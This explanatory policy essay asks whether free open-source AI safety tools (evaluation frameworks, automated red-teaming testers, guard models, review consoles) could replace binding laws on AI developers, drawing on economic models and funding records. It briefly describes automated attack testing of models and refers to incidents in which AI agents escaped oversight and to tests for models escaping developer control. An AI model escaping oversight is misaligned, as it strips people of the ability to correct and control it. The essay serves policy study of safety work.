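# Can Shared Open-Source Safety Tools Replace Binding Rules on AI Developers?

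## The tools, the rules and what replacing one with the other would take

An AI safety tool is software, or sometimes an AI model, that people use to test an AI system for dangerous or unwanted behaviour or to filter its inputs and outputs. Companies, charities and governments give away many of these tools. Legislators in the European Union and three American states have passed binding rules for the firms that build the most powerful models, and authorities can punish firms that break them. Some advocates see the free tools as a better route to safety than the rules. Whether the tools could replace the rules depends on what the tools are, who uses them and what the rules require.

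Most safety tools are open source, meaning their licences let anyone use, study, change and share them. A model is open-weight if its publisher releases only its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model, and a deployer is one that uses someone else's model in a product or service. A small deployer has few staff and no safety team.

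### What the tools do

An evaluation framework runs standard tests on an AI model and records the scores. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, published one called Inspect in May 2024 and uses it for many of its own tests of advanced models, according to its *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook*. According to the Institute's documentation, *Inspect*, a test has three parts. The dataset is a table of questions and their right answers. The solver puts each question to the model and collects the reply, perhaps after asking the model to reason aloud or criticise its first attempt. The scorer compares the reply with the right answer, either by matching text or by asking another model to grade it. In one sample from the introductory example, Jackson leaves a room where the boots are in the bathtub, Chloe moves them to the pantry, and the model has to answer where they were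 at the beginning. The Institute supplies more than 200 ready-made tests with the framework. Inspect gives the user a score but does not define which score is bad enough to keep a model off the market, so there is no such threshold unless the user sets one.

Automated attack testers send a model large numbers of the kind of inputs a hostile user might try, and report which ones got past its defences. Specialists call this red teaming, a term from computer security. The chipmaker NVIDIA backs a tester called garak, which covers more than 120 categories of weakness by NVIDIA's count. The home page, NVIDIA's *garak*, gives the project's aim as lifting "the LLM security poverty line" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of model behind chatbots). Microsoft's PyRIT began in 2022 as a set of scripts that the company's red team wrote for its own use, according to Help Net Security's *PyRIT*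 article. Microsoft (2024) gave it away, saying it hoped to help "every organization across the globe" innovate responsibly. The current release has a command-line scanner and a graphical interface, and it can test a finished application as well as a model on its own, according to the project page, Microsoft's *PyRIT*.

Guard models, by contrast, check text or images against a stated safety policy while a product is running. Meta's Llama Guard 4 labels a user's prompt or a chatbot's reply safe or unsafe and lists the categories of harm that unsafe ones fall under, according to its model page, NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. Those categories come with the model, whereas with gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in October 2025, the deployer writes the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to pick out posts about cheating.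 The forum gives the model its policy along with each post, and the model returns a verdict and its reasoning. The forum can change the policy by editing the text, whereas an older sort of filter, which learns from thousands of labelled examples without using the written policy, would need new training.

Both guard models are open-weight, but on different terms. OpenAI uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, modify and deploy the model. Meta releases the Llama Guard family under its own community licence and requires users to request access, according to the *Llama Guard* page in Mozilla's documentation.

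The last kind of tool is the review console, for decisions that people want a human to make. One example is Coop, from ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a nonprofit that started in February 2025 with money from technology firms and foundations. When a detector or a user flags a message, Coop queues it, sends it to a reviewer with the right permissions, shows the surrounding context and logs the decision, according to ROOST's *Coop* page. If the material shows child sexual abuse, Coop can also file a report with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American body that collects such reports. Version 1.0 came out in June 2026. Much of what passes through a console like this is ordinary user posts, though ROOST's *Coop 1.0* announcement also names AI companions among the products that need one.

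Evaluation frameworks mostly serve developers, academics and government institutes, the groups that the UK AI Security Institute lists as the evaluation community. Attack testers serve both developers and deployers. Guard models and review consoles are mainly for deployers, especially those who build on open-weight models. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a meeting of more than 45 specialists, explains that most closed models accessed over the internet come with some filters built in, while someone who downloads an open model has to add them.

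A free guard model can give a small deployer a filter it would otherwise not have. Large developers such as OpenAI and Microsoft did not need free tools in order to test. OpenAI adapted gpt-oss-safeguard from a tool it already ran internally, and Microsoft's red team had used PyRIT for about two years before outsiders saw it.

### What the rules demand

Today's binding rules apply to developers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington policy institute CSIS, points out that the California and New York laws place duties on no one else. Except where another source is cited, the list of duties below draws on a summary of the European and American laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models (METR, 2026).

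Several requirements recur across these laws. A developer must test a model before release for a short list of grave risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. It must write and publish a safety plan that explains how it assesses those risks and what it will do about them. Under the American state laws, it must then follow that plan, and in California it faces a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. It must also report serious incidents to a public authority by a deadline that ranges from 24 hours to 15 days, depending on the law and the harm.

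Outside audits are rarer. Illinois will require one every year from 2028, but the auditor will check whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. In Europe, the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models, can run its own evaluations, bring in independent experts and demand access to source code, according to the Commission's *Article 92* page.

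The power to stop a release is the strongest demand and the rarest. *Article 93* lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In the United States, three proposals before Congress would let a new regulator block dangerous models, but none had become law when *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them.

Most of these duties set a minimum practice for everyone the rule covers. None requires a developer to use particular software.

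### The case for tools and the case against relying on goodwill

Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, made the case for free tools when ROOST launched at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its *ROOST* post argues that many start-ups, nonprofits and governments want to use AI responsibly but lack even the basic safety tools that large technology companies have. In ROOST's words, "a legal mandate doesn't write the code", so a law can order such an organisation to filter its chatbot without making it any more able to do so.

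Speed and cost are also arguments for the tools. PyRIT and Inspect were public by the middle of 2024, while the first Illinois audits are due in 2028. ROOST reports that an organisation with tens of millions of users, which it does not name, cut its yearly bill for safety software by about 95 per cent after moving to Coop. The figure is the organisation's own estimate, but free software with modest hosting costs is clearly cheaper than a commercial contract.

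OpenUK, a British industry body for open technology, takes the argument much further. Its chief executive, Amanda Brock, told the news site Tech.eu that governing AI through open source tools was "the only plausible route to governance and safety" that still left room for innovation, and contrasted this approach with the European Union's "cumbersome and complex AI Act" (*New ROOST initiative launches at Paris AI Summit*, 2025). In its summary *AI Action Summit* (2025), OpenUK praises a shift "from rules to tools" and applies the slogan "tools not rules" to ROOST's launch.

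ROOST does not argue that tools can replace rules. It wrote in its June 2026 announcement that regulation may set the standard and that open source software is how smaller platforms meet it. That month, Juliet Shen, ROOST's head of product, used the slogan "tools for your rules" in a podcast, Off Protocol's *Policy Without Tools Is Just Poetry*. She meant the content rules that each platform writes for itself, so she was not endorsing legislation either. Still, OpenUK claims that tools can substitute for rules by achieving the same effect without them, while ROOST claims that tools and rules are complements that make each other work better. Evidence that Coop helps a small platform protect its users supports ROOST's claim but barely supports OpenUK's.

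The opposing side objects to self-regulation, not to free software. In September 2026 a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund wrote to the leaders of the US Senate after a summer of incidents in which AI agents had escaped oversight. The letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), calls for safety standards set and enforced by the government, and for mandatory independent audits. It mainly argues that voluntary commitments, public promises that no authority can enforce as such, "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The letter is advocacy and offers more assertion than proof. Auditors have gathered data on whether developers keep their promises.

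The state laws reflect a middle view, which holds that AI changes too fast for detailed commands. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, accepts this premise and concludes that the right place to start is *mandatory* transparency, which is already a binding rule. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by thirteen authors with Scott Singer as lead writer, defends a similar bargain in which companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own safety practices and government bodies get the power to verify what the companies claim.

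The two camps are largely worried about different organisations. Mozilla and ROOST are thinking of those that would take precautions if they had the means. The Senate letter concerns those that have ample means but, according to the letter, too little reason to hold back. A free tool directly addresses the first problem, but it helps with the second only if a developer adopts it, runs it honestly and acts on the result.

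### Four conditions for replacing a rule

For a tool to replace a rule, all of the following have to be true at once.

1. The tool exists and works. Tests of guard models, attack testers and evaluation frameworks are the direct evidence.
2. The tool stays maintained. Maintainers are the people who review changes, fix faults and issue releases, and when they drift away a tool slowly loses its usefulness (maintenance decay). Economic models of shared goods predict how likely that is. Funding records, code repositories and case reports of neglected projects show how often it happens.
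3. Those who pose the risk use the tool. The difference between those who could benefit from a tool and those who use it is the adoption gap. Measurements of adoption, with and without a legal requirement, bear on its size, as do surveys of small deployers and audits of developers.
4. The duty is one that software can perform. This is mostly a matter of reading the legal texts beside the tools.

None of the first three is safe to assume. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), a comparison of red teaming in AI and cybersecurity, reports that AI testing tools are largely research code, often without regular maintenance. Soon after ROOST launched, Fatima Faisal Khan noted in *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* (2025) that Meta, Reddit and Snap were missing from its supporters, and that small teams may lack the expertise to adapt free tools even when they want them. François and colleagues,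 who favour open tools, concede that without stable regulation, fear of reputational damage is often the main motive for safety measures. They see regulation and easier tools as measures to use together.

Whether software can perform a duty depends on the duty, and testing is the most promising case. Inspect and garak can run thousands of trials that no human team would have the patience for. But NVIDIA, which backs garak, still treats red teaming by people as a critical part of its release decisions, and Help Net Security cautions that PyRIT automates the mundane part of the work and does not replace the manual part. A testing rule also obliges developers to run the test before release, on the model that customers will actually get, and no tool imposes that obligation.

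Incident reporting comes closest to full automation. Institute of Global Politics' *ROOST Announces Coop and Osprey* describes Coop's built-in connection for the mandatory reporting of child abuse material, so the software can do the paperwork once a reviewer has made the decision. Platforms want this feature because the law requires them to report. The first step is also harder with AI incidents, because someone inside the developer has to recognise that something went wrong and be willing to tell an authority.

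Shared tools are further from replacing the remaining duties. Software can help someone draft a safety plan, but in California the plan has force because breaking it can bring a fine. Inspect's logs would make an auditor's work much easier, but they cannot make the auditor independent of the developer, and an audit's value depends on that independence. A guard model can flag or block a single reply, but it cannot stop a release, and OpenAI leaves it to whoever runs gpt-oss-safeguard to decide "how, if at all" to use its output. A regulator's power to recall a model is meant for cases in which the developer does not want to withdraw it.

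### Security software as the comparison

Open source AI safety tools are only a few years old, so much of the evidence on upkeep and adoption has to come from elsewhere, and open source security software is the best available source. Security tools do a similar job, helping defenders find weaknesses before someone else does. The AI attack testers descend directly from them, and garak is a self-described vulnerability scanner. The policy debate is also similar, because a tool that finds weaknesses also helps people who want to exploit them. The US cybersecurity agency CISA, whose argument François and colleagues adopt, describes a general consensus among security specialists that publishing such tools does defenders more good than harm.

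Khan draws two lessons from the security record of open-source software, which is long enough to include failures. Many people reading the same code often find faults faster. But a widely used component that few people maintain can endanger products everywhere, as happened in 2021 when a serious flaw came to light in log4j, a logging component. Three differences limit how far this record applies to AI safety tools.

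When an attacker exploits a hole in security software, the victim eventually notices and the maintainers learn what to fix. Many AI failures don't produce this kind of feedback. François and colleagues cite speech-to-text systems that inserted invented medical treatments into patients' records, where a busy doctor may never spot them. Guard models are fairly similar to security software in this respect, because people attack them deliberately. The comparison is weaker for tests of rare and grave risks, where a test could be useless for years before anyone found out.

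Harm from AI also falls more on outsiders than harm from poor security does. A firm with poor security often endangers itself, because its own data leaks and its own systems stop, though attackers also use hijacked computers against third parties. The people whom an AI system harms may never have been its customers. François and colleagues mention asylum seekers who depended on faulty machine translation, and they compare the problem to car design, where a larger vehicle can please its buyer and raise the risk for everyone else on the road. When the harm falls on others, a developer or deployer has less selfish reason to install a safety tool than a firm has to install a security patch. Voluntary adoption rates in security are therefore probably an optimistic guide to adoption in AI.

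Finally, a few developers dominate AI. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, whereas security software has millions of users. A regulator can realistically watch eight firms, and eight firms could quickly agree on common tools if they chose to. But if one of them declines, there are too few others to make up for it, and an adoption rate measured across thousands of ordinary businesses is a poor guide to what that one firm will do. The security record is a much better guide for deployers, because they are numerous, mostly small and, like small users of security software, short of time, money and people who know how the tools work.

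## Economic models: why users of a free tool underpay, and when a rule changes that

A free safety tool depends on someone continuing to pay for its upkeep and on firms taking the trouble to use it. Different people make these decisions for different reasons. Economists have models of both, and a rule matters much more in some of them than in others. Unless they come from a source, the numbers in the examples only illustrate how the incentives fit together and are not estimates for real tools.

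### Who pays for upkeep

A public good is not used up when people use it, and nobody can stop non-payers from using it. Open source software comes close to this, because one firm's copy leaves no less for others and the licence lets anyone use it. Let *C* be the yearly cost of maintaining a tool and *b* one firm's yearly gain from it. Underpayment is a risk when each firm's *b* is smaller than *C* but the sum of all the *b*s is larger. The tool is then worth its cost, but no firm would pay for it on its own.

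Suppose that 100 firms each gain 20 from a tool that costs 500 a year to maintain. If they split the bill equally, each would pay 5 and come out 15 ahead. But if only one firm pays, its 5 won't maintain the tool, and if 99 firms pay, the remaining firm will almost certainly get the tool anyway. All 100 firms therefore have the same reason to free-ride, which means using a shared good without contributing to its cost.

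Firms can have a reason to pay voluntarily. If the maintainers would shut the project down unless they raised the full 500, and exactly 50 firms had pledged 10 each, any firm that withdrew would save 10 but lose a benefit of 20. All 50 would therefore stay, but only as long as each believed the project depended on its own 10. Software maintenance rarely has such a clear threshold. When a tool loses one small sponsor, fixes come slightly more slowly, and the sponsor hardly notices.

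The American economist Mancur Olson worked out the general theory in 1965. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action*, Olson (2008) names two conditions, either of which can lead a group's members to contribute to what they want. One is small numbers. In a group of ten identical members, each gets a tenth of the benefit from its own effort, compared with a millionth in a group of a million. The other is what Olson calls selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Unions make membership a condition of the job, medical associations offer members journals, referrals and insurance, and governments compel contributions through taxes.

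If another firm would gain 600 from the tool, it would pay the full cost of 500 itself and still come out 100 ahead, while the other hundred firms would pay nothing. Olson calls this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small". PyRIT and gpt-oss-safeguard look somewhat like examples of it, since Microsoft and OpenAI each had a use for their tool before giving it away.

The small firms benefit from this arrangement, but the sponsor decides what gets built. Suppose it can build a version worth 600 to itself and 20 to each of the others, or one worth 550 to itself and 40 to each of the others. It picks the first, even though the total value is 2,600 for the first and 4,550 for the second. A sponsor whose customers all write in English has little reason to pay for a guard model that also works in Swahili. The sponsor also stops paying for improvements once it has as much as it wants,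 and in Olson's analysis the smaller users, who already have that much for free, add nothing. If the sponsor's own gain drops from 600 to 450, it stops paying altogether, even though the other firms are still getting 2,000 a year from the tool.

The cost of a tool can also fall. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by AI researchers, reports that AI coding agents can greatly speed up work on small open source projects and already handle the first pass on bug reports and proposed changes. If agents cut the yearly cost in the example from 500 to below 20, any one of the hundred small firms would gain by paying alone, and the underpayment problem would disappear. This seems to me much more plausible for small projects like a test library than for a guard model, which someone has to retrain.

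Running a tool costs money as well. Tan and colleagues call large AI models "impure public goods" because the files are free but useless without chips and energy. They compare the models to a library of free books that has grown so large that ordinary readers have to hire a guide. A guard model is a smaller case of the same thing, since it is free to download but costs money to run on every message a customer sends.

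### Building a tool and using it are different problems

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Hal Varian, an economist then at Berkeley, separates three ways the safety of a system can depend on the effort of several parties, and illustrates them with a city's defences. In the total-effort case, safety depends on the sum of everyone's work, like the strength of a wall that many people build. In the weakest-link case, the wall is only as good as its lowest point. In the best-shot case, the city has several walls and only the highest one matters.

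A simple formula shows how these differ. Let the chance of failure be *e*^(−*x*), where *x* is the effort that counts, and let each firm value a working system at 10 and pay 1 per unit of effort. A firm on its own stops when the chance of failure reaches 1 in 10, because further effort would cost it more than it gains.

With 100 such firms under total effort, the chance of failure is still 1 in 10, because once any firm has brought it that low, no other firm gains by adding more effort. The best level for the group is 1 in 1,000, since 100 firms benefit. Varian proves that as identical users join, their total voluntary effort stays the same while the total that would be best for the group rises. If the firms differ, the one with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work, and the same is true under best shot.

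The weakest-link case has no free-riding of this kind, because a firm that does less also lowers its own safety. With 100 identical firms, the best voluntary outcome is also the best outcome for the group. But worse outcomes are stable too, because no firm gains by doing more than the one doing least. Differences between firms also make the outcome worse. If two firms both value safety at 10 but have effort costs of 1 and 0.1, the low-cost firm alone would cut the chance of failure to 1 in 100. Together they only cut it to 1 in 10, the level that suits the high-cost firm, although about 1 in 18 would be best for the two combined.

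Building a tool is mostly a total-effort problem, because money, bug reports, fixes and new test cases add up. It is also partly a best-shot problem, since once one team has written a good test for a given weakness, everyone can copy it. So popularity alone does not maintain a tool, though one keen sponsor can be enough to keep it maintained.

Use of a shared tool is closer to a weakest-link problem, at least where people seek harmful help, because someone refused by nine chatbots can still get help from a tenth that doesn't refuse. The weakest-link model doesn't fit ordinary faults, since a chatbot that gives its own customers bad advice hurts them whatever other firms do.

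The legal remedy depends on which model applies. For total effort, Varian shows that it is enough to charge the others' losses to the party that can prevent failure at the lowest cost. For the weakest link, strict liability, which makes a party pay for a failure however careful it was, does not work in general. A party that expects full compensation has no reason to make any effort, and the weakest link needs effort from everyone. Varian's solution is a standard of due care, with liability only for those who fall below it. A minimum practice in AI law does something close to this. The standard also gives everyone the same level of effort to aim at, which helps when several outcomes are stable.

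A free tool can strengthen the weakest link without a law by lowering the cost of effort. If it cuts the high-cost firm's cost from 1 to 0.1, both firms end up at 1 in 100, provided the high-cost firm values safety at 10. If that firm values safety at 0.1, it makes no effort even at the lower cost.

### When one firm's precautions depend on another's

In 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie. The bomb was loaded in Malta and transferred at Frankfurt and London, and neither airport inspected it. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag from an airline that doesn't. In *Interdependent Security* (2002), Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal start from this problem and ask how it affects an airline's decision whether to screen bags.

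Two identical firms each decide whether to protect themselves at cost *c*. An unprotected firm has a probability *p* of causing its own failure and a probability *q* of passing a failure to the other firm. Protection removes the risk a firm creates but not the risk from the other firm. A failure costs *L*, and a second failure adds nothing. With *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.5, *L* = 100 and *c* = 15, firm A's expected costs are as follows.

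| | Firm B protects itself | Firm B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A protects itself | *c* = 15 | *c* + *qL* = 65 |
| Firm A does not | *pL* = 20 | *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* = 60 |

If B protects itself, A does too as long as *c* is below *pL*, which is 20. If B does not, A's expected cost is *c* + *qL* with protection and *pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL* without it, so A protects itself only if *c* is below *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, which is 10. The threshold is lower because protection reduces A's risk by less when harm can still spread from B.

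A cost of 15 lies between the thresholds, so both outcomes are stable. If each firm expects the other to take precautions, both do, and each spends 15. If each expects the other not to, neither does, and each faces an expected loss of 60. Kunreuther and Heal see a good case for regulation here, and the firms would welcome a rule that binds both, since moving from the second outcome to the first saves each of them 45.

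A free tool that cuts the cost to 9 has the same effect as the rule, because each firm then protects itself whatever the other does. The tool works as a subsidy in kind. In the example, a subsidy of just over 5 would be enough, as would a fine of just over 5 on any unprotected firm. Kunreuther and Heal point out that somebody has to pay for the subsidy, while firms that comply never pay the fine. A free tool therefore leaves open who funds its upkeep.

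The tool may not have to reach both firms. If it lowers only A's cost, to 9, A protects itself whatever B does. B's cost is still 15, but B then protects itself too because its neighbour is protected. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) studies this kind of tipping among firms that differ from one another. An industry association could produce the same result. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' association could have required screening and let members refuse bags from airlines that did not screen.

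The number of firms matters when one failure can spread to all of them. A bomb in a bag destroys one plane, but one infected computer can infect a whole network. In the network case, the lower threshold for *n* firms is *p*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1)*L*. With *q* at 0.1, it falls from 18 for two firms to 2.7 for twenty, so a firm that expects the others to be careless will turn down even a very cheap tool.

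How much of this applies to AI depends on *q*. A faulty chatbot at one company does not usually break the chatbot at another. Failures might spread through AI agents that act on other firms' systems, or through customers losing trust in a whole class of products, but *q* is probably small for most deployers. When *q* is zero, both thresholds equal *pL*, each firm's choice no longer depends on what the others do, and a rule has no coordination problem to solve.

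Developers do depend on one another through competition. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes stricter standards of evidence for safety research and treats their adoption as a coordination problem, because a laboratory that adopts them first, on its own, is at a disadvantage. In Navaie's pilot check of ten research papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, none cited an outside replication, audit or attack test of its main claim. This is weak evidence, since a single coder checked only ten papers, but it is what we would expect to see in the stable bad outcome.

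### Harm that falls on outsiders

So far, the firms in the model bear all of the loss themselves. Suppose instead that they bear only 40 per cent of it, so that a failure costs the firm 40 and other people 60. The thresholds fall to 8 and 4. Suppose also that the tool's licence is free but fitting it into a product takes staff time worth 9. Neither firm then protects itself, whatever the other does, even though spending 9 per firm would prevent an expected loss of 60 per firm.

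Both firms would still prefer that both be protected. Each bears 24 of that expected 60 when neither is protected, but would bear only 9 if both were. If they agree to protect themselves, though, either can save 1 by quietly breaking the agreement, because it would then bear 8 instead of 9. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting but both are worse off if both defect. A promise between the firms is therefore worth little unless somebody can check it and punish a breach.

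If the firms' share of the loss falls to 10 per cent, their interests change again. Each now bears only 6 of the 60, less than the 9 that protection costs, so the firms are better off as a group if nobody takes precautions. No industry association would then press for precautions, however well it could enforce them. Outsiders would gain from precautions, but Olson observes that groups such as consumers, taxpayers and the unemployed hardly ever organise to pursue their common interests. The people whom AI systems might harm are just as scattered, and many won't know they are among them until the harm occurs.

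This argument for a rule holds even when *q* is zero, which makes it the stronger one for AI. Kunreuther and Heal make a similar case for building codes, since a collapsing building does damage that its owner never pays for. But the argument depends on the size of the integration cost and of each firm's share of the loss. If better design cut the integration cost from 9 to 3, firms that bore 40 per cent of the loss would all protect themselves and the rule would be redundant. At a 10 per cent share the thresholds are 2 and 1, so firms would adopt only a tool that took almost no effort to integrate.

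Courts could instead make firms pay for the damage they cause, which would restore the missing incentive. Kunreuther and Heal like the idea in theory but doubt it would work in practice, because proving the cause of a loss is slow and expensive. After Lockerbie, it took many months of forensic work to trace one suitcase. Proof would be harder still in cases like those François and colleagues describe, where patients' records contain invented treatments, because the victim may never learn of the error. Liability is itself a legal duty, so it doesn't support the view that tools can replace law.

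### A rule on deployers, on developers or on both

Usually one firm creates a general-purpose AI model and another adapts it for a particular use. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models these firms as a generalist and a specialist, roughly a developer and a deployer, and adds a regulator. The regulator moves first and sets a minimum level of safety for one or both firms. The firms then bargain over how to split the revenue. Next, the generalist chooses how safe to make the model, and the specialist can make it safer. If either firm walks away, both get nothing.

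In the simplest version, revenue equals the product's final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the two firms split revenue equally, a firm that adds an amount *a* gains *a*/2 in revenue and pays *a*², so its profit is highest at *a* = 0.25. Both firms add that much, so the product's safety reaches 0.5 and each firm makes a profit of 0.1875.

If the regulator requires only the specialist to reach 0.49, slightly below the 0.5 the product reaches without a rule, the generalist can add nothing and rely on the specialist to make up the difference. The specialist then spends 0.2401 to earn 0.245, a very small profit, while the generalist earns 0.245 for no effort. Safety drops from 0.5 to 0.49. That loss is small, but with the same numbers any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety, and a floor of 0.38 makes the product about a quarter less safe than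 it would be with no rule. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor backfires in this way for every split that gives both firms a share. A floor at or above the unregulated level cannot backfire in this way.

Setting safety floors for both firms has a very different effect. In an example from Laufer and colleagues, the floor is 0.5 for the generalist and 1 for the specialist. Safety doubles, and with an equal split each firm earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. The firms could not achieve this through promises alone. If the generalist built to 0.5 because the specialist promised to reach 1, the specialist would do best to add only 0.25 instead of 0.5. The generalist would then earn 0.125, less than it did without the floors. The rule makes the promise credible, which Laufer and colleagues think may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

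In this model, a free tool that halves the specialist's cost leads the specialist to add 0.5 instead of 0.25, which raises the final product's safety to 0.75. The generalist doesn't cut back, because without a floor any safety it leaves out is missing from the final product. The tool therefore improves safety without a rule, but if a regulator then set a floor just below 0.75 for the specialist alone, the floor would backfire.

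The result is a reason for caution about rules on deployers, but the California and New York laws place duties on developers. In a worked example with three specialists, Laufer and colleagues found that a safety floor for the generalist alone raised safety slightly for all three, while a floor for the specialists alone lowered it for two. They also solved 49,686 games in which firms choose performance as well as safety, and again found that regulating specialists alone can backfire and that regulating both sides can bring gains.

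The model makes the favorable assumption that customers pay firms for safety, so both firms want some of it even without regulation. It leaves out third parties and assumes that everybody can measure safety and that breaches bring strict penalties. A floor of 0.49 is meaningless without reliable tests, so this case for a rule depends on evaluation frameworks being available.

### Do private motives fill the gap?

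Companies do give away software, so a model in which nobody ever contributes is wrong about them. The usual reply to Olson is that contributors get something non-contributors don't, such as a reputation, an edge in hiring, or influence over what becomes the standard. Olson's own theory includes such benefits, which he calls selective incentives. If paying 5 towards the tool in the first example also brings a firm goodwill worth 6, all 100 firms pay. Tan and colleagues add that what looks like a gift economy in open source often rests on sponsorship, paid jobs and subsidies.

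These motives better explain why organisations release AI safety tools than why they maintain them. Microsoft had already written PyRIT for its own red team, so publishing it took little extra work and brought credit. Fixing somebody else's bug three years later takes more work and brings less credit. Tan and colleagues argue that safety work such as red teaming and monitoring needs steady investment, which volunteers and underfunded organisations can't reliably provide. They also warn that companies such as Meta can stop releasing models or tighten the licences at any time.

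Influence over standards is probably the most durable of these motives, since it lasts as long as people use the tool. It should also worry outsiders most, because a developer that pays for the standard test of dangerous behaviour has some say in what the test measures and no reason to design a test that its own models fail.

None of this gives a firm a reason to *use* a tool when the harm falls on others. Reputation could, if customers could see which firms take precautions. Kunreuther and Heal, for example, suggest that airlines with screening publicly name those without it. But customers can't see whether an AI developer ran its tests on the version now on sale, or what it did with the results.

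### Governing a shared good without the state

Kunreuther and Heal also point to the work of Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how users of shared resources such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems develop norms of their own. Her cases seriously challenge the view that the only choices are free-riding and government. In the groups that succeed, members tend to know who belongs, watch each other and punish those who break the rules.

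Heavy use doesn't wear out software as it does a pasture, but software lacks people to maintain it. A project with a known circle of maintainers and corporate users could organise that upkeep without a law. The handful of developers that the California law covers could probably do the same for a shared evaluation framework. By Olson's reasoning, they are few enough to bargain, and each would notice if another stopped contributing.

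Getting developers to use the framework honestly is harder, because they would have to monitor one another's unreleased models, which are among the most closely guarded things they own. Small deployers number in the thousands and mostly don't know each other, so they can't realistically monitor one another. The herders and fishers Ostrom studied also suffered themselves when the resource failed. When an AI translation is faulty, the harm falls on people outside the industry, such as the asylum seekers who depend on it, and even a well-run club of developers gives them no say.

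## Who pays for shared tools: the funding records

Olson's theory predicts that a few large organisations will pay for a shared good while most users pay nothing. The people who run open source security and infrastructure describe much the same pattern. In the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free* (2025), a joint letter, eight organisations complain that a small group of benefactors pays for most of the public registries from which programmers download software components, while most large commercial users contribute nothing. The signatories are asking for money and provide no financial accounts, so the letter is testimony from interested parties.

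The actual sums are harder to establish because nobody keeps a shared record. Announcements mix money that a donor has promised, money that a fund has granted, and credits that recipients can spend only on the donor's own products.

### What free software is worth and what it costs to keep

Economists value free software by its replacement cost or its value to users. Replacement cost is the cost of writing the software again, once. Researchers often estimate it with the Constructive Cost Model, a formula that converts the amount of code into months of programmers' work. Value to users is the total they would have to spend if the software vanished and each of them had to build or buy a substitute.

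Suppose a testing library has a replacement cost of $1 million, and 2,000 firms use it that would each otherwise spend $100,000 on a substitute. Its value to users is then $200 million. Neither estimate includes the cost of maintaining it, which might be $150,000 a year. A campaigner can cite the $200 million to show what is at stake, but not as evidence of underfunding, because the project may already receive the $150,000 it needs.

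Domenech Burin (2026) adds in *Measuring the Invisible* that valuation models rest on simplified assumptions about how projects work, while real projects vary greatly in size, age and organisation. Total spending is also hard to measure, because companies commonly support open source by letting employees work on it during paid hours, and those wages don't appear in lists of grants.

### Who pays for security software

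Alpha-Omega, a fund housed within the Linux Foundation, began in February 2022 with $5 million from Google and Microsoft, and Amazon Web Services later became its third main donor. In 2023 it made ten grants to eight organisations, worth just over $2.8 million, according to Alpha-Omega (2024). The fund reports an average grant of just over $350,000, but that is the average per organisation, and the average per grant was nearer $280,000. By March 2026 it had made more than 70 grants totalling over $20 million, according to the Linux Foundation (2026). The grant totals count money awarded rather than promised, so they are some of the firmest figures available.

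The Linux Foundation announced a further $12.5 million that month, for Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) to manage. It listed seven donors: Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft owns GitHub, and DeepMind is part of Google, so the seven donors belong to five corporate groups. AWS put in $2.5 million. The Linux Foundation calls the money grants, while Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* calls it a pledge.

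In 2022 the Linux Foundation and OpenSSF estimated that their plan for fixing open source security would cost about $150 million over two years. OpenSSF's *10-Point Open Source and Software Supply Chain Security Mobilization Plan Released* (2022) puts the initial pledges at just over $30 million, a fifth of that. OpenSSF's technical council gave $100,000 to five of its own initiatives in 2024 and $663,248 to 14 in 2025, according to OpenSSF's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). The same report lists $5.8 million invested in 14 critical projects in 2025. Alpha-Omega is an associated project of OpenSSF, so adding the two organisations' figures together risks counting some grants twice.

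Some of the largest contributions are usage credits, not cash. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations under Project Glasswing, a programme that lets selected organisations use an Anthropic model to find security flaws, according to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*. Anthropic's $35 million Defender Advantage Fund also consists of credits, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits can help a maintainer find and repair flaws, but they don't pay the maintainer, and they probably cost the donor less than their face value.

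GitHub's training programme for maintainers similarly helps both sides. GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* reports that participants from 71 projects fixed more than 1,100 flaws that the company's scanner had found, and that 80 per cent of the projects switched on three or more of GitHub's security features.

The totals don't separate upkeep from new work either. AWS says Alpha-Omega's spending has included full-time security engineers, audits and better release tooling. Alpha-Omega's *Quarterly Report Q3 2025* (2025) reports that the Apache Software Foundation was testing a new release system and that the Node.js project, which makes widely used software for running web servers, fixed critical flaws.

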